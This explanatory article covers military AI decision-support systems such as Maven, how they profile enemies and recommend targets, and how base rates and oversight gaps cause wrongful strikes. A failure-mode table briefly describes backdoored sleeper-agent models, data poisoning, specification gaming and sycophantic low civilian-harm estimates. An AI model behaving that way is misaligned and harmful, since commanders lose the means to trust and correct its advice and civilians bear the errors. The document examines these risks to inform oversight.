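# Machine profiling of enemies and automated response recommendations: how they mislead commanders, and what oversight is needed

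## What the systems do, from raw data to a recommended response

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and interprets data and offers assessments or options to a person, who makes the formal decision. Armed forces use such software for much routine work, from ordering ammunition to scheduling flights. They also use it to profile enemies and recommend responses. An adversary profile is a machine-made description of who or what belongs to an enemy, how the enemy behaves, or what it intends. The recommended response may be a target, a weapon to use against the target, or a whole plan of action.

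Several armed forces already work this way. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System, and reports that China is experimenting with its own systems.

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, whereas a decision-support system needs a person to order the shot. Autonomous weapons are older than the current interest in AI. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators chose that setting. The difference between the two kinds of system can be small in practice, because the screen that shows the recommendation may also have the button that sends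 the order. Even so, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the US military's main decision-support system for targeting and command. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops in the field. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over and still leads the work. Much of what follows comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

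The original problem was that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, while data from other sources was held in separate systems that did not exchange it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts spent about 3 percent of their time analysing and the rest assembling the data.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break any system of this kind into six functions:

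- **Ingest.** The software takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, supply data and even social media, and joins them in one knowledge base. The Maven installation at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting.
- **Generate.** It derives information to suit each user's job. An artillery officer gets likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to fire on them; the head of a regional command gets unusual enemy behaviour, an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterring it.
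- **Enable.** Users build their own displays and arrange their own sequence of work.
- **Automate.** It carries out routine steps once somebody has decided. After a person approves a strike, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit.
- **Share.** Other authorised users see the same knowledge base, or a filtered part of it.
- **Interface.** It exchanges data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

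Profiling and recommending both belong to the generating function, but sharing can also spread errors. An outdated record in a common knowledge base reaches every headquarters that uses it, whereas a bad entry in one unit's spreadsheet might have stayed within that unit.

The user sees all this on a map. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and live drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user works within a single program to pick one of these detections, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

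Maven has spread quickly through the American military. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the large headquarters that direct American operations by region or function. By early 2026 every combatant command held licences, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all of them were using the system. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The number of users is less certain. The director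 of the agency then in charge of Maven put it at 20,000 active users in 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, but this assumes that the number keeps doubling every six months, a growth rate that comes from Palantir.

Nearly all claims about Maven's performance are about speed. The best known is that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That claim compares an exercise with a war, and it counts targets per person. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. None of these figures comes with an error rate.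 CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no measurement of either.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary prose. The first was Claude, from the company Anthropic. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries a BBC report of October 2026, cites people familiar with the work. Analysts organised satellite and drone imagery in Maven, then fed it to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to compile the one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

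The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and on 5 October 2026 a department official said that all use of its products had ended. Six days later, Sankar said in a television interview that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with freely downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the users who build applications choose among them. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports his assurance that the change had no operational impact. However, Sankar was describing the whole department, not Maven specifically, and his company sells Maven. Replacing a model can take substantial work. In March, one source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts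 of its software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. The change also makes older test results less useful, because what testers learned about the quality of Claude's advice may not hold for its successors.

### Three levels of adversary profile

The yellow box around a lorry and a paragraph on what a foreign government wants are both profiles of an enemy, but they come from quite different systems and fail in different ways.

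The simplest level is identity, meaning whether a person, vehicle or building is the enemy's. A classifier estimates this. Engineers train it on examples that people have already labelled, such as thousands of pictures of missile launchers and thousands of other vehicles, until it has captured the patterns that distinguish the two groups. Given a new picture, it returns a score. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability that the object is a launcher only if somebody has confirmed, on pictures like the ones now coming in, that objects with that score are launchers nine times in ten. To turn the score into a label, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the software marks the object as a launcher.

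The software can wrongly mark a person or site as enemy (a false positive) or leave a real enemy unmarked (a false negative). Lowering the threshold finds more launchers but also marks more delivery lorries, while raising it does the reverse. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, so choosing one means judging which error is worse. An analyst can catch false positives by checking the yellow boxes, but she will find false negatives only if she also searches outside them.

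The base rate is the share of a population that truly has the property a system looks for. Because launchers are rare and lorries are common, even a classifier that seldom mistakes a lorry for a launcher may be wrong about a large share of the vehicles it marks as launchers. A test on equal numbers of launchers and lorries will not reveal this. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it is used in. Snow, a new paint scheme or a decoy can cause it. War itself causes it, since frightened civilians change their routes, their phones and where they sleep.

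For individual people, the input is more often records than pictures (who called whom, who moved where, who belongs to which group), and the classifier scores how closely a person's records resemble those of known fighters. The scoring and the threshold work in the same way, but the evidence for the label is less direct. A photograph can show a launcher, but it can't show that someone belongs to an armed group. It also can't show a building's present use, because a picture of the roof does not reveal who works inside. These labels depend on other records and are only as current as those records.

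The next level up is predicting what a unit will do. One common approach starts with a list of plans the enemy might be following and the moves each plan would produce. As reports come in, the software gives more weight to plans that fit the observed moves and less to the others. If bridging equipment heads for a river and artillery shifts to cover the bank, for example, a crossing becomes the favoured explanation. But a feint is designed to produce the same moves, and the software cannot select a plan that is missing from the list, however well it would have fitted. Other software uses no list of plans. It learns what normal activity looks like in an area and reports departures from it. This can be very useful, provided the user remembers that unusual activity is not necessarily hostile.

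Intent is the hardest thing to assess, meaning what the opposing leadership wants and what it would accept. The tool used for this is a language model. A user gives it a description of the situation, perhaps with some intelligence reports and past speeches, and asks it to reason as the opponent. The model produces text that plausibly continues from that material, based on patterns in its training data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible responses. He was describing what the tools are for, not reporting test results.

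The answer is prose, usually without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust and no obvious way to count false positives. A more important difference is how easily the answer can be checked afterwards. Someone can often check whether a lorry was a launcher. A forecast of movement can be checked within days, though the forecaster's own side may have changed the outcome by reacting to it. Intentions may stay hidden for decades, and some leaders have not made up their minds. Developers therefore have plenty of labelled vehicles to train and test on, fewer labelled campaigns, and hardly any reliable labels for what a government privately wanted.

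### From a profile to a recommendation

The most basic output is a ranked target list. Ranking requires both the profile and a measure of how much each target matters to the commander's aims. The order of the list is itself a recommendation, because a busy staff starts at the top.

The next step is to pair weapons with targets. This step most resembles ordinary commercial software, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the allocation of aircraft to missions with the routing programs of FedEx, UPS and Amazon. The quantities are mostly measurable and mostly concern one's own side, such as fuel, distance and the weapons already on the aircraft. The program does not check the profile, so it can work as designed and still select the ideal bomb for a wrongly identified building.

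A course of action is one complete option presented to a commander for what a force might do. It depends on how the enemy responds, so any error in the forecast of enemy behaviour carries over into it. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant in plain language about conditions on the battlefield, receives several proposed courses of action and advances parts of one from the same window. The scenario was built to show planned features, though Batir's description of the current tools is similar. Strategic advice covers whether a government should threaten, strike, wait or negotiate, and it depends on an interpretation of the adversary's intent. The less an output depends on measurable quantities such as fuel and distance, the less there is to check it against before somebody acts on it.

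### One target through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from choosing aims, through finding, checking and approving a target, to striking it and assessing the result. Sankar objects to talk of AI picking targets and calls targeting a process. Software acts at several points in that process, and a person acts at several others. In the invented example below, a warehouse at the edge of a port may hold anti-ship missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the timings used here for planned air strikes, for which American doctrine allows 72 hours from guidance to take-off.

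1. **Aims (72 to 60 hours before).** The commander wants attacks on shipping to stop, and the staff turns that into written guidance. People do this part.
2. **Finding.** A classifier scores a long vehicle at the loading bay above the threshold and a yellow box appears. The software links it to an intercepted radio call and a two-year-old report on the warehouse. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
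3. **Checking and nomination (60 to 36 hours before).** Analysts establish what the building is, who uses it and what stands next to it. Software retrieves the records and a language model may draft the summary. People then nominate the warehouse for a prioritised list of targets. Staffs have lately built these lists in spreadsheets and slides that drift out of step with one another, and the CSET authors warn that such mismatches risk civilian deaths or strikes on friendly troops. A single shared platform would remove that particular danger.
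4. **Matching (48 to 18 hours before).** Software proposes aircraft and munitions and may estimate the damage to the surroundings. A planner chooses.
5. **Approval.** A commander authorises the strike, with a military lawyer's advice.
6. **Orders and strike.** Software fills in the long, rigidly formatted order that tells each crew when to fly, where to refuel and which frequency to use. Crews carry it out.
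7. **Assessment.** Software compares images from before and after. Analysts judge whether the strike worked, and their findings feed the next list.

Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a faster process, for which only a few aircraft stand ready. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine this process with a capable system. The target is about to move, so an analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already overhead. The software offers one, flags that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and revises its estimate of the damage. The officer, the commander and the lawyer then weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes, and they have very little time to question the estimate itself.

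In either version, people approve something at nearly every step. They can do so without reviewing it, that is, without checking the grounds for approval against evidence. The analyst in step 2 can do both because she has the picture in front of her. The commander in step 5 may have a place on a list, a one-page brief and a damage estimate, and software may have helped produce all three. If the two-year-old report on the warehouse is out of date, nobody will discover that in step 5 without going back to the source.

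## Three views on machine advice to commanders

A commander who approves a strike from a ranked list, a one-page brief and a damage estimate may be better informed than any of her predecessors, but she may also be approving a decision that was shaped before she saw it. People who study these systems disagree about which description fits. Some think machine advice improves command and want armed forces to expand its use quickly. Others would limit it to tasks where tests have shown that it works. A third group argues that approving the final recommendation does not give a commander control over the decision, and would refuse some uses altogether.

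The groups overlap. Emelia Probasco of CSET, for instance, published the best-known figure on how much work Maven saves and is also the first author of one of the fullest accounts of how such systems fail.

### Better than an unaided staff

Supporters begin with the mistakes staffs make without machine advice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, along with older disasters such as Napoleon's invasion of Russia. They write that large staffs and rigorous procedures have not ended such mistakes. No commander has a perfect staff, so a fair test would compare the software with tired people who have too much to read.

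The volume of material is a strong argument for using software. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures. Without software, most of those pictures go unseen, along with any warning in them. Software also needs no sleep and is not affected by stress. The law gives this argument some weight, because commanders must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and must assess information from all available sources. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation otherwise among the critics, accepts in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that well-designed software may help them do so.

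Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not address whether software would have prevented the mistakes in Belgrade or Kunduz. That depends on the kind of mistake. Software can help when the right information exists and nobody has connected it to the target, but if the records are wrong, reading them faster only produces the wrong answer sooner.

Commanders also want speed. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports on a video that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, released in the second week of the war, when his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In 2003, one of the CSET authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly have to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen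 known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Every new mission takes aircraft, crews and tankers from other missions, which forces changes throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to rework the plan in minutes and show planners the options.

Some supporters make a moral case too. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson describes how the colonel who led Project Maven won over the leaders of Clarifai, a start-up whose workers were uneasy. He argued that greater precision would help people fight better and get better results on the battlefield. Another person told her that the United States regularly makes mistakes at war and that many on the project wanted to do something about it.

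Supporters most often cite a comparison in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2,000 in the 2003 targeting cell. That cell handled time-critical targets, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the XVIII Airborne Corps' development exercises. The corps built its version of Maven through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised the whole process, from finding possible targets and filtering out the unlawful ones to firing. They started with basic simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

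This comparison measures staff effort. If the output really was equal, each person did the work of about a hundred. The comparison does not measure how many targets were correctly identified, either in the exercises or in 2003. Two cells of the same size could each produce 100 targets a day, one with two errors and the other with ten, and the comparison would not distinguish them. The organisers of an exercise could count such errors, because they know what they put on the range, but Probasco gives no figure. She does report one encouraging case, in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

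Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. The saved effort may therefore go into making more decisions. If 20 people split the work equally, with one person per decision, each decision would get 72 seconds.

Shyam Sankar of Palantir makes larger claims, and his company earns money when armed forces believe them. In a television interview that Democracy Now! rebroadcast, he said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the same work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That implies that the labour needed per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. His other figure, 1,000 strikes in four hours, would make the same person about ten times faster again, assuming a 40-hour week. His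 figures vary so much that they are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

Opponents reply that speed and volume were not what went wrong in Belgrade or Kunduz, and that slowing down can save lives. The ICRC cites US Army guidance that recommends "tactical patience", a deliberate pause to learn more, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Much of the rest of the reply is in the supporters' own paper. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may stop double-checking because they believe the system already does it, and that leaders who see data arrive in seconds may cut the people and time that judgement still needs. They are much more guarded than Cooper or Sankar about civilian harm, concluding that the tools could reduce it or increase it, depending largely on how well leaders introduce and oversee them.

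### Useful within limits

King Croesus of Lydia attacked Persia after an oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did, but the empire he destroyed was his own. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) use the story to introduce their argument in *AI for Military Decision-Making*. They accept the use of decision-support software, but want commanders to ask what a system is for, whether its data support its conclusions, and how its users will understand the answers.

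The question of scope arises partly from distribution shift. A model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston might not find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. When the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020, models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail. The subject of the prediction also matters. A missile follows known physical laws, so software can calculate where it will land. Weather also follows physical laws, and instruments measure it everywhere, yet forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human decisions are much harder to predict, because nobody has comparable laws for them or can observe opinions and plans directly.

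Some uncertainty also remains however much data a system has. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. After *n* flips, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is 0.5/√*n*. With 10,000 flips the error is only half a percentage point, but the next flip is still even odds. Similarly, nobody can expect to guess a random rock-paper-scissors player's next move more than one time in three, even with a record of every earlier game. Intelligence on an enemy can likewise improve estimates of the odds without revealing what the enemy will choose. Probasco and colleagues most want commanders to give up the belief, expressed in a Russian text they quote, that AI will achieve "eliminating uncertainty".

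Data about an enemy are also scarce, and the enemy tries to distort them. Developers of a model that predicts uprisings from social media posts have plenty of posts, but at most a few hundred uprisings to test it against. Simulated data can fill the gap for tanks and missiles, whose behaviour engineers can test. They are much less useful for political decisions, because the simulation contains only what its builders already believe. According to Probasco and colleagues, few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. Staffs still use them because they help to organise a decision and challenge assumptions. This is reasonable, provided nobody treats the models' output as a forecast.

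Whether an output is safe can depend on who uses it. An intelligence officer who knows the reports may spot what a language model's summary left out, but a senior commander who has read only the summary can't. Language models can also produce a made-up justification that fits what the user expects, and in research such explanations have made people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. The problem grows when a product is meant to handle every kind of question. Some early demonstrations presented a single "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. A user has no obvious way to tell which of those functions anyone has tested.

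Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a longer list of failures, including deliberate attacks.

| Where it arises | Failure | How it can mislead a commander |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attack | Data poisoning | An enemy corrupts the training data, and the model learns errors that are hard to detect later |
| Enemy attack | Manipulated inputs | False sensor data during operations lead the model to misidentify a target |
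| Enemy attack | Sleeper agent | A model with hidden tampering behaves normally in tests and turns against its users when a trigger appears |
| Training | Specification gaming | The model learns a goal slightly different from the intended one, such as preferring targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter |
| Training | Goal misgeneralisation | A sensible goal works badly in new conditions, such as following doctrine against an enemy who fights irregularly |
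| Training | Sycophancy | The model gives users the answer they want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm |
| Training | Escalation | The model recommends escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences |
| Users | Automation bias | People accept the output without enough independent checking |
| Users | Confirmation bias | People question the output less when it matches what they already think |
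| Users | Cognitive offloading | People leave the reasoning to the system |
| Users | Deskilling | People lose the ability to make the assessment themselves |

A perfectly reliable model would remove the training failures but not the users' habits, so better engineering alone would not satisfy the two authors. They say that experiments have produced the technical failures in advanced models and that these failures could plausibly affect military systems. The list therefore shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in the field.

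Advocates of limits would let armed forces keep the tools, but they want rules on when to use them, along with testing and trained operators. Their model is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire by itself, though crews turn on its automatic setting only under strict conditions.

Supporters of faster adoption can answer that limits could leave commanders slower than their enemies. Australian defence researchers whom Probasco and colleagues quote expect adversaries who adopt such technology to decide much faster. A commander who waits for a validated tool may face an enemy who adopted one without waiting for validation. The ICRC raises a different problem, which is that limits work only if somebody can tell when a system has gone outside them. Systems that learn from data can fail in ways that testers could not anticipate, and the failure may look just like a normal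 answer.

### Clausewitz and the limits of calculation

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, makes a more general case for caution. An Italian Army major, he draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose book *On War* officers still study. Clausewitz doubted that anyone could reduce war to fixed rules, and Gallitelli takes three reasons from him:

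- Counts of troops and guns leave out courage, the will to fight and the quality of the commander.
- Each side reacts to the other, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to.
- Much of the information in war is unreliable or simply wrong.

War differs from many of the problems on which machine learning has done well, such as weather forecasting, because an enemy reacts to what is done with the predictions. An enemy who notices that certain movements bring an airstrike will stop making them, and the profile built from his past movements will start to match other people who still move that way.

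Gallitelli's main historical example is the American body count in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had brought business methods from Ford to the Pentagon. In a war where captured ground meant little, the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Units exaggerated it to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would have been a poor guide to whether the Viet Cong would give up. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the measure effective.

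He sees the same weakness in COA-GPT, an experimental program from the Army Research Laboratory in which a language model proposes courses of action and a simulation scores them. A plan gains 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and loses 10 when a friendly unit dies or retreats. The program also counts casualties on both sides. For example, a plan that destroys four enemy units and loses one of its own would score 30, while a plan that goes around the enemy, takes one important bridge and loses nobody would score 10. The second plan may be the better way to win despite its lower score. The score also leaves out civilian deaths and the enemy's will to continue.

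Gallitelli still supports using machine advice within limits. He values a program that can produce dozens of plans in seconds, when a human staff usually has time for two or three. He also accepts using force ratios and casualty estimates to decide how many troops a task needs, but he objects to treating them as predictions of who will win. He wants humans to remain in charge.

Clausewitz gives good reasons to distrust a precise score for a battle plan, but he can't show that a staff officer's guess is any better, because that would take a test of both on the same problems. He was writing about human commanders, who face bad information and unpredictable enemies just as much as software does.

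### Approval without control

Critics point out that by the time a commander is asked to approve a target list, the software has already affected which sites are on it, their order, the evidence shown for each and the alternatives offered. Rosen and Anderson-Samways agree that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", although their remedy is better safeguards. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes this influence in terms of what decision-makers can "anticipate, compare and justify" before they act.

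Suppose the software offers three ways to strike the warehouse from the earlier example, but doesn't offer the option of watching the building for another day to find out who works there. The commander compares the three carefully and picks the one that endangers the fewest dock workers. She has exercised real judgement, and a record of the meeting would show it. But unless she thinks of waiting herself, she has chosen how to strike without considering whether to hold off.

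A related problem appears when software merges several steps into one output. Arthur Holland Michel, whose report the ICRC commissioned, warns that the person's role may shrink to "either approving or negating a proposed plan". Before, different people might have identified the vehicle, judged the threat and chosen the weapon, and each could have noticed a mistake. Now one person decides whether to trust the whole result. Suppose a recommendation depends on five independent steps, each right 95 percent of the time. All five will be right only 77 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). People who check each step can stop an error where it starts, but a person who sees only the final output knows at most that nearly one recommendation in four contains a mistake somewhere.

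Holland Michel argues that even a careful user who is willing to question the output may be unable to, because the assumptions behind it are hidden. Here the critics disagree with Probasco and colleagues, who expect much from trained operators. An officer can learn in training that a system makes mistakes, but training alone can't give her the evidence she would need to find one.

Another objection comes from the law, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Excessive" has no unit of measurement, but software produces numbers, such as an estimate of the dead, and a busy staff may start to treat a low number as permission. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is pushing the law itself towards mechanical and seemingly objective tests. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*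 traces the same habit of counting from Vietnam to present systems. It stresses that commanders must exhaust their precautions both before and while they weigh harm against advantage. For example, even if the damage estimate for a noon strike is low, they must still ask whether a night strike would kill nobody.

The ICRC is harshly critical of new military technologies but does not ask armed forces to refuse all machine advice. In its *Frequently asked questions*, it writes that these technologies "often increase risks and cause significant harm" instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. It insists that people make the legal judgements, and it says that relying on one system's output alone to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy the law. It urges particular caution with tools that predict or recommend courses of action. In a submission to the United Nations,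 however, it also says that commanders may use decision-support tools and that good ones may reduce civilian harm.

More than 3,000 Google employees went further, signing a letter against Project Maven that said "Google should not be in the business of war". Anthropic's limits were narrower and allowed Claude to help with targeting in the war with Iran. Critics broadly agree on what is wrong with approval at the end, but not on which uses to forbid.

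Military leaders reply that the critics confuse help with command. They distinguish AI that supports the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to destroying it, from AI that controls it, as Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) reports. A supporter could add that staff officers have always shaped the commander's choice by deciding which reports to pass up and which plans to present. A program that offers dozens of plans where a staff had time for three may widen that choice.

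This reply is good but incomplete. Dozens of plans from the same model may all leave out the same possibility. A commander can also ask a staff officer, whom she may have known for years, what he left out and why. A language model asked the same question can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. Whether the commander keeps control therefore depends on whether she has the time and means to check what the list omits and why, which researchers can study.

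### Four questions of fact

Part of the dispute is about values, such as whether a machine should have any role in a decision to kill. The rest is about four questions that evidence could answer: whether the profiles are accurate, whether software can predict intent, whether the recommendations are sound, and whether commanders catch the errors. Few participants state their predictions outright, so the answers below are what their arguments imply.

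| Question | If the systems improve command | If they are useful within limits | If approval is not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the profiles accurate? | Yes, more so than the work of an unaided staff, and they improve with use | Yes, in conditions close to the training data, and much less so elsewhere | Perhaps on average, but with hidden errors that fall on civilians whose lives the data describe badly |
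| Can software predict intent? | To a useful degree, because it finds patterns that people miss | Rarely, because data are few and the enemy adapts | No, and a confident answer will carry more authority than it deserves |
| Are the recommendations sound? | Yes, and they arrive sooner | Yes for routes and fuel, but often not for plans that depend on the enemy's response | They favour what software can count and leave out options such as waiting |
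| Do commanders catch the errors? | Yes, because a person reviews every strike | Trained people do, if they have enough time | Often not, even with training, because they can't see how the result arose |

The first and last rows are related. Suppose a system recommends *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and commanders catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong strikes is then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). With 1,000 targets and an error rate of 10 percent, commanders who catch nine errors in ten let 10 wrong strikes through. If they catch two in ten, they let 80 through. A supporter who finds the profiles only moderately accurate can therefore still defend the system if commanders catch most of the errors. If they catch few, avoiding wrong strikes depends almost entirely on the machine's accuracy.

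The formula also shows how both sides could be right about civilian harm. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, commanders catch the same proportion of errors as before, and the armed force uses the saved time to strike ten times as many targets. Each strike is then safer than under the old staff, as the supporters promised, but five times as many strikes hit the wrong target.

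## How often people and sites are wrongly marked as enemy

Armed forces rarely publish the share of their recommended targets that are wrong. The public instead gets an accuracy figure, often through a leak. How misleading that figure is depends largely on the base rate.

### Rare fighters and long lists

In a hypothetical region with 1,000,000 adults, 2 percent are fighters. A classifier finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

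1. There are 20,000 fighters (2 percent of 1,000,000), and the classifier flags 18,000 of them (90 percent).
2. There are 980,000 other people, and the classifier flags 9,800 of them (1 percent).
3. The list therefore has 27,800 names, and 9,800 of these, or 35 percent, belong to people who are not fighters.

The classifier flags only 1 percent of non-fighters (its false-positive rate), but 35 percent of the people it flags are not fighters. A commander needs the second figure before she approves a strike on a flagged person. If she hears only the first, she might expect just one in a hundred flagged people to be a non-fighter.

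If only 0.2 percent of the adults are fighters, the same classifier flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fighters and 9,980 of the 998,000 others, so 85 percent of the 11,780 people on the list are not fighters. An armed force could get this result by testing its software in a militant stronghold and then using it on a whole province. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters found and *f* the false-positive rate, the number of wrong names for each correct one is ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/*s*). This is 49 × 1/90, or about 0.54, when 2 percent of the adults are fighters, and 499 × 1/90, or about 5.5, when 0.2 percent are.

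The table shows the effect of a stricter and a looser threshold in the earlier example of a region where 2 percent of people are fighters. The rates for both thresholds are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Names on the list | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12,000 (60%) | 980 (0.1%) | 12,980 | 8% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 27,800 | 35% |
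| Loose | 19,400 (97%) | 49,000 (5%) | 68,400 | 72% |

Names added by lowering the threshold are wrong much more often than the average name on the list. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 40,600 people, of whom only 1,400 are fighters, so 97 percent of the additions are mistakes. An error rate measured at one threshold therefore cannot be applied to the names added when staff lower the threshold.

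### Who counts as a fighter

All these figures assume that somebody knows who the fighters are. In practice, evaluators compare the software's output with labels from intelligence officers, and those labels depend on how "enemy" is defined as well as on facts. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people and officers confirm that 900 of them belong to the enemy organisation. The error rate is 10 percent. But if 150 of the 900 are clerks or rescue workers, the same list has an error rate of 25 percent when only fighters count as enemies.

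If the definition of an enemy is loose enough to include clerks, a classifier trained on it will also flag other people who live and communicate like clerks.

Civilians are harder to label than fighters because nobody keeps a list of confirmed civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a common workaround called positive unlabelled learning. Engineers label a group of suspected members, leave everyone else unlabelled, and have the software search the unlabelled people for those who resemble the group. A person it flags may be an undiscovered fighter or a civilian with similar habits. Evaluators will therefore overstate the error rate if they count everyone flagged this way as a mistake, and hide the errors if they count everyone as a discovery. To estimate the rate accurately, they have to investigate a random sample of these people using evidence that the software did not have.

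### A search for couriers in Pakistan

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides dated June 2012, describes such a test in unusual detail. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, wanted to find al-Qaida couriers from phone records alone. They had to search about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, with only seven known pairs of phone number and SIM identity to learn from. The software measured 80 features of how each phone travelled and made calls. Another presentation in the *SKYNET* papers lists suspicious habits, including frequent changes of SIM card, frequent power-downs and only taking incoming calls, all of which a poor person with an old battery could easily show.

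The analysts trained the software on six of the seven known pairs and on random Pakistani phones, then checked whether it could pick out the seventh. They repeated this test for each pair. They assumed that the random phones did not belong to couriers, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare. Their best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. With the threshold set so that the software missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. With extra training examples, this fell to 0.008 percent.

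Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that a false-positive rate of 0.18 percent would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones. A rate of 0.008 percent would wrongly flag 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the software would have found 500 of them, and about 90 percent of its flags would still have been wrong at the lower rate.

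Both rates are also less reliable than they look. Seven cases are too few to estimate reliably how many couriers the software would miss. If it found four of the seven, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. To get the extra training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The software also measured travel, so if any of these numbers also served as test cases, the analysts had made the test easier.

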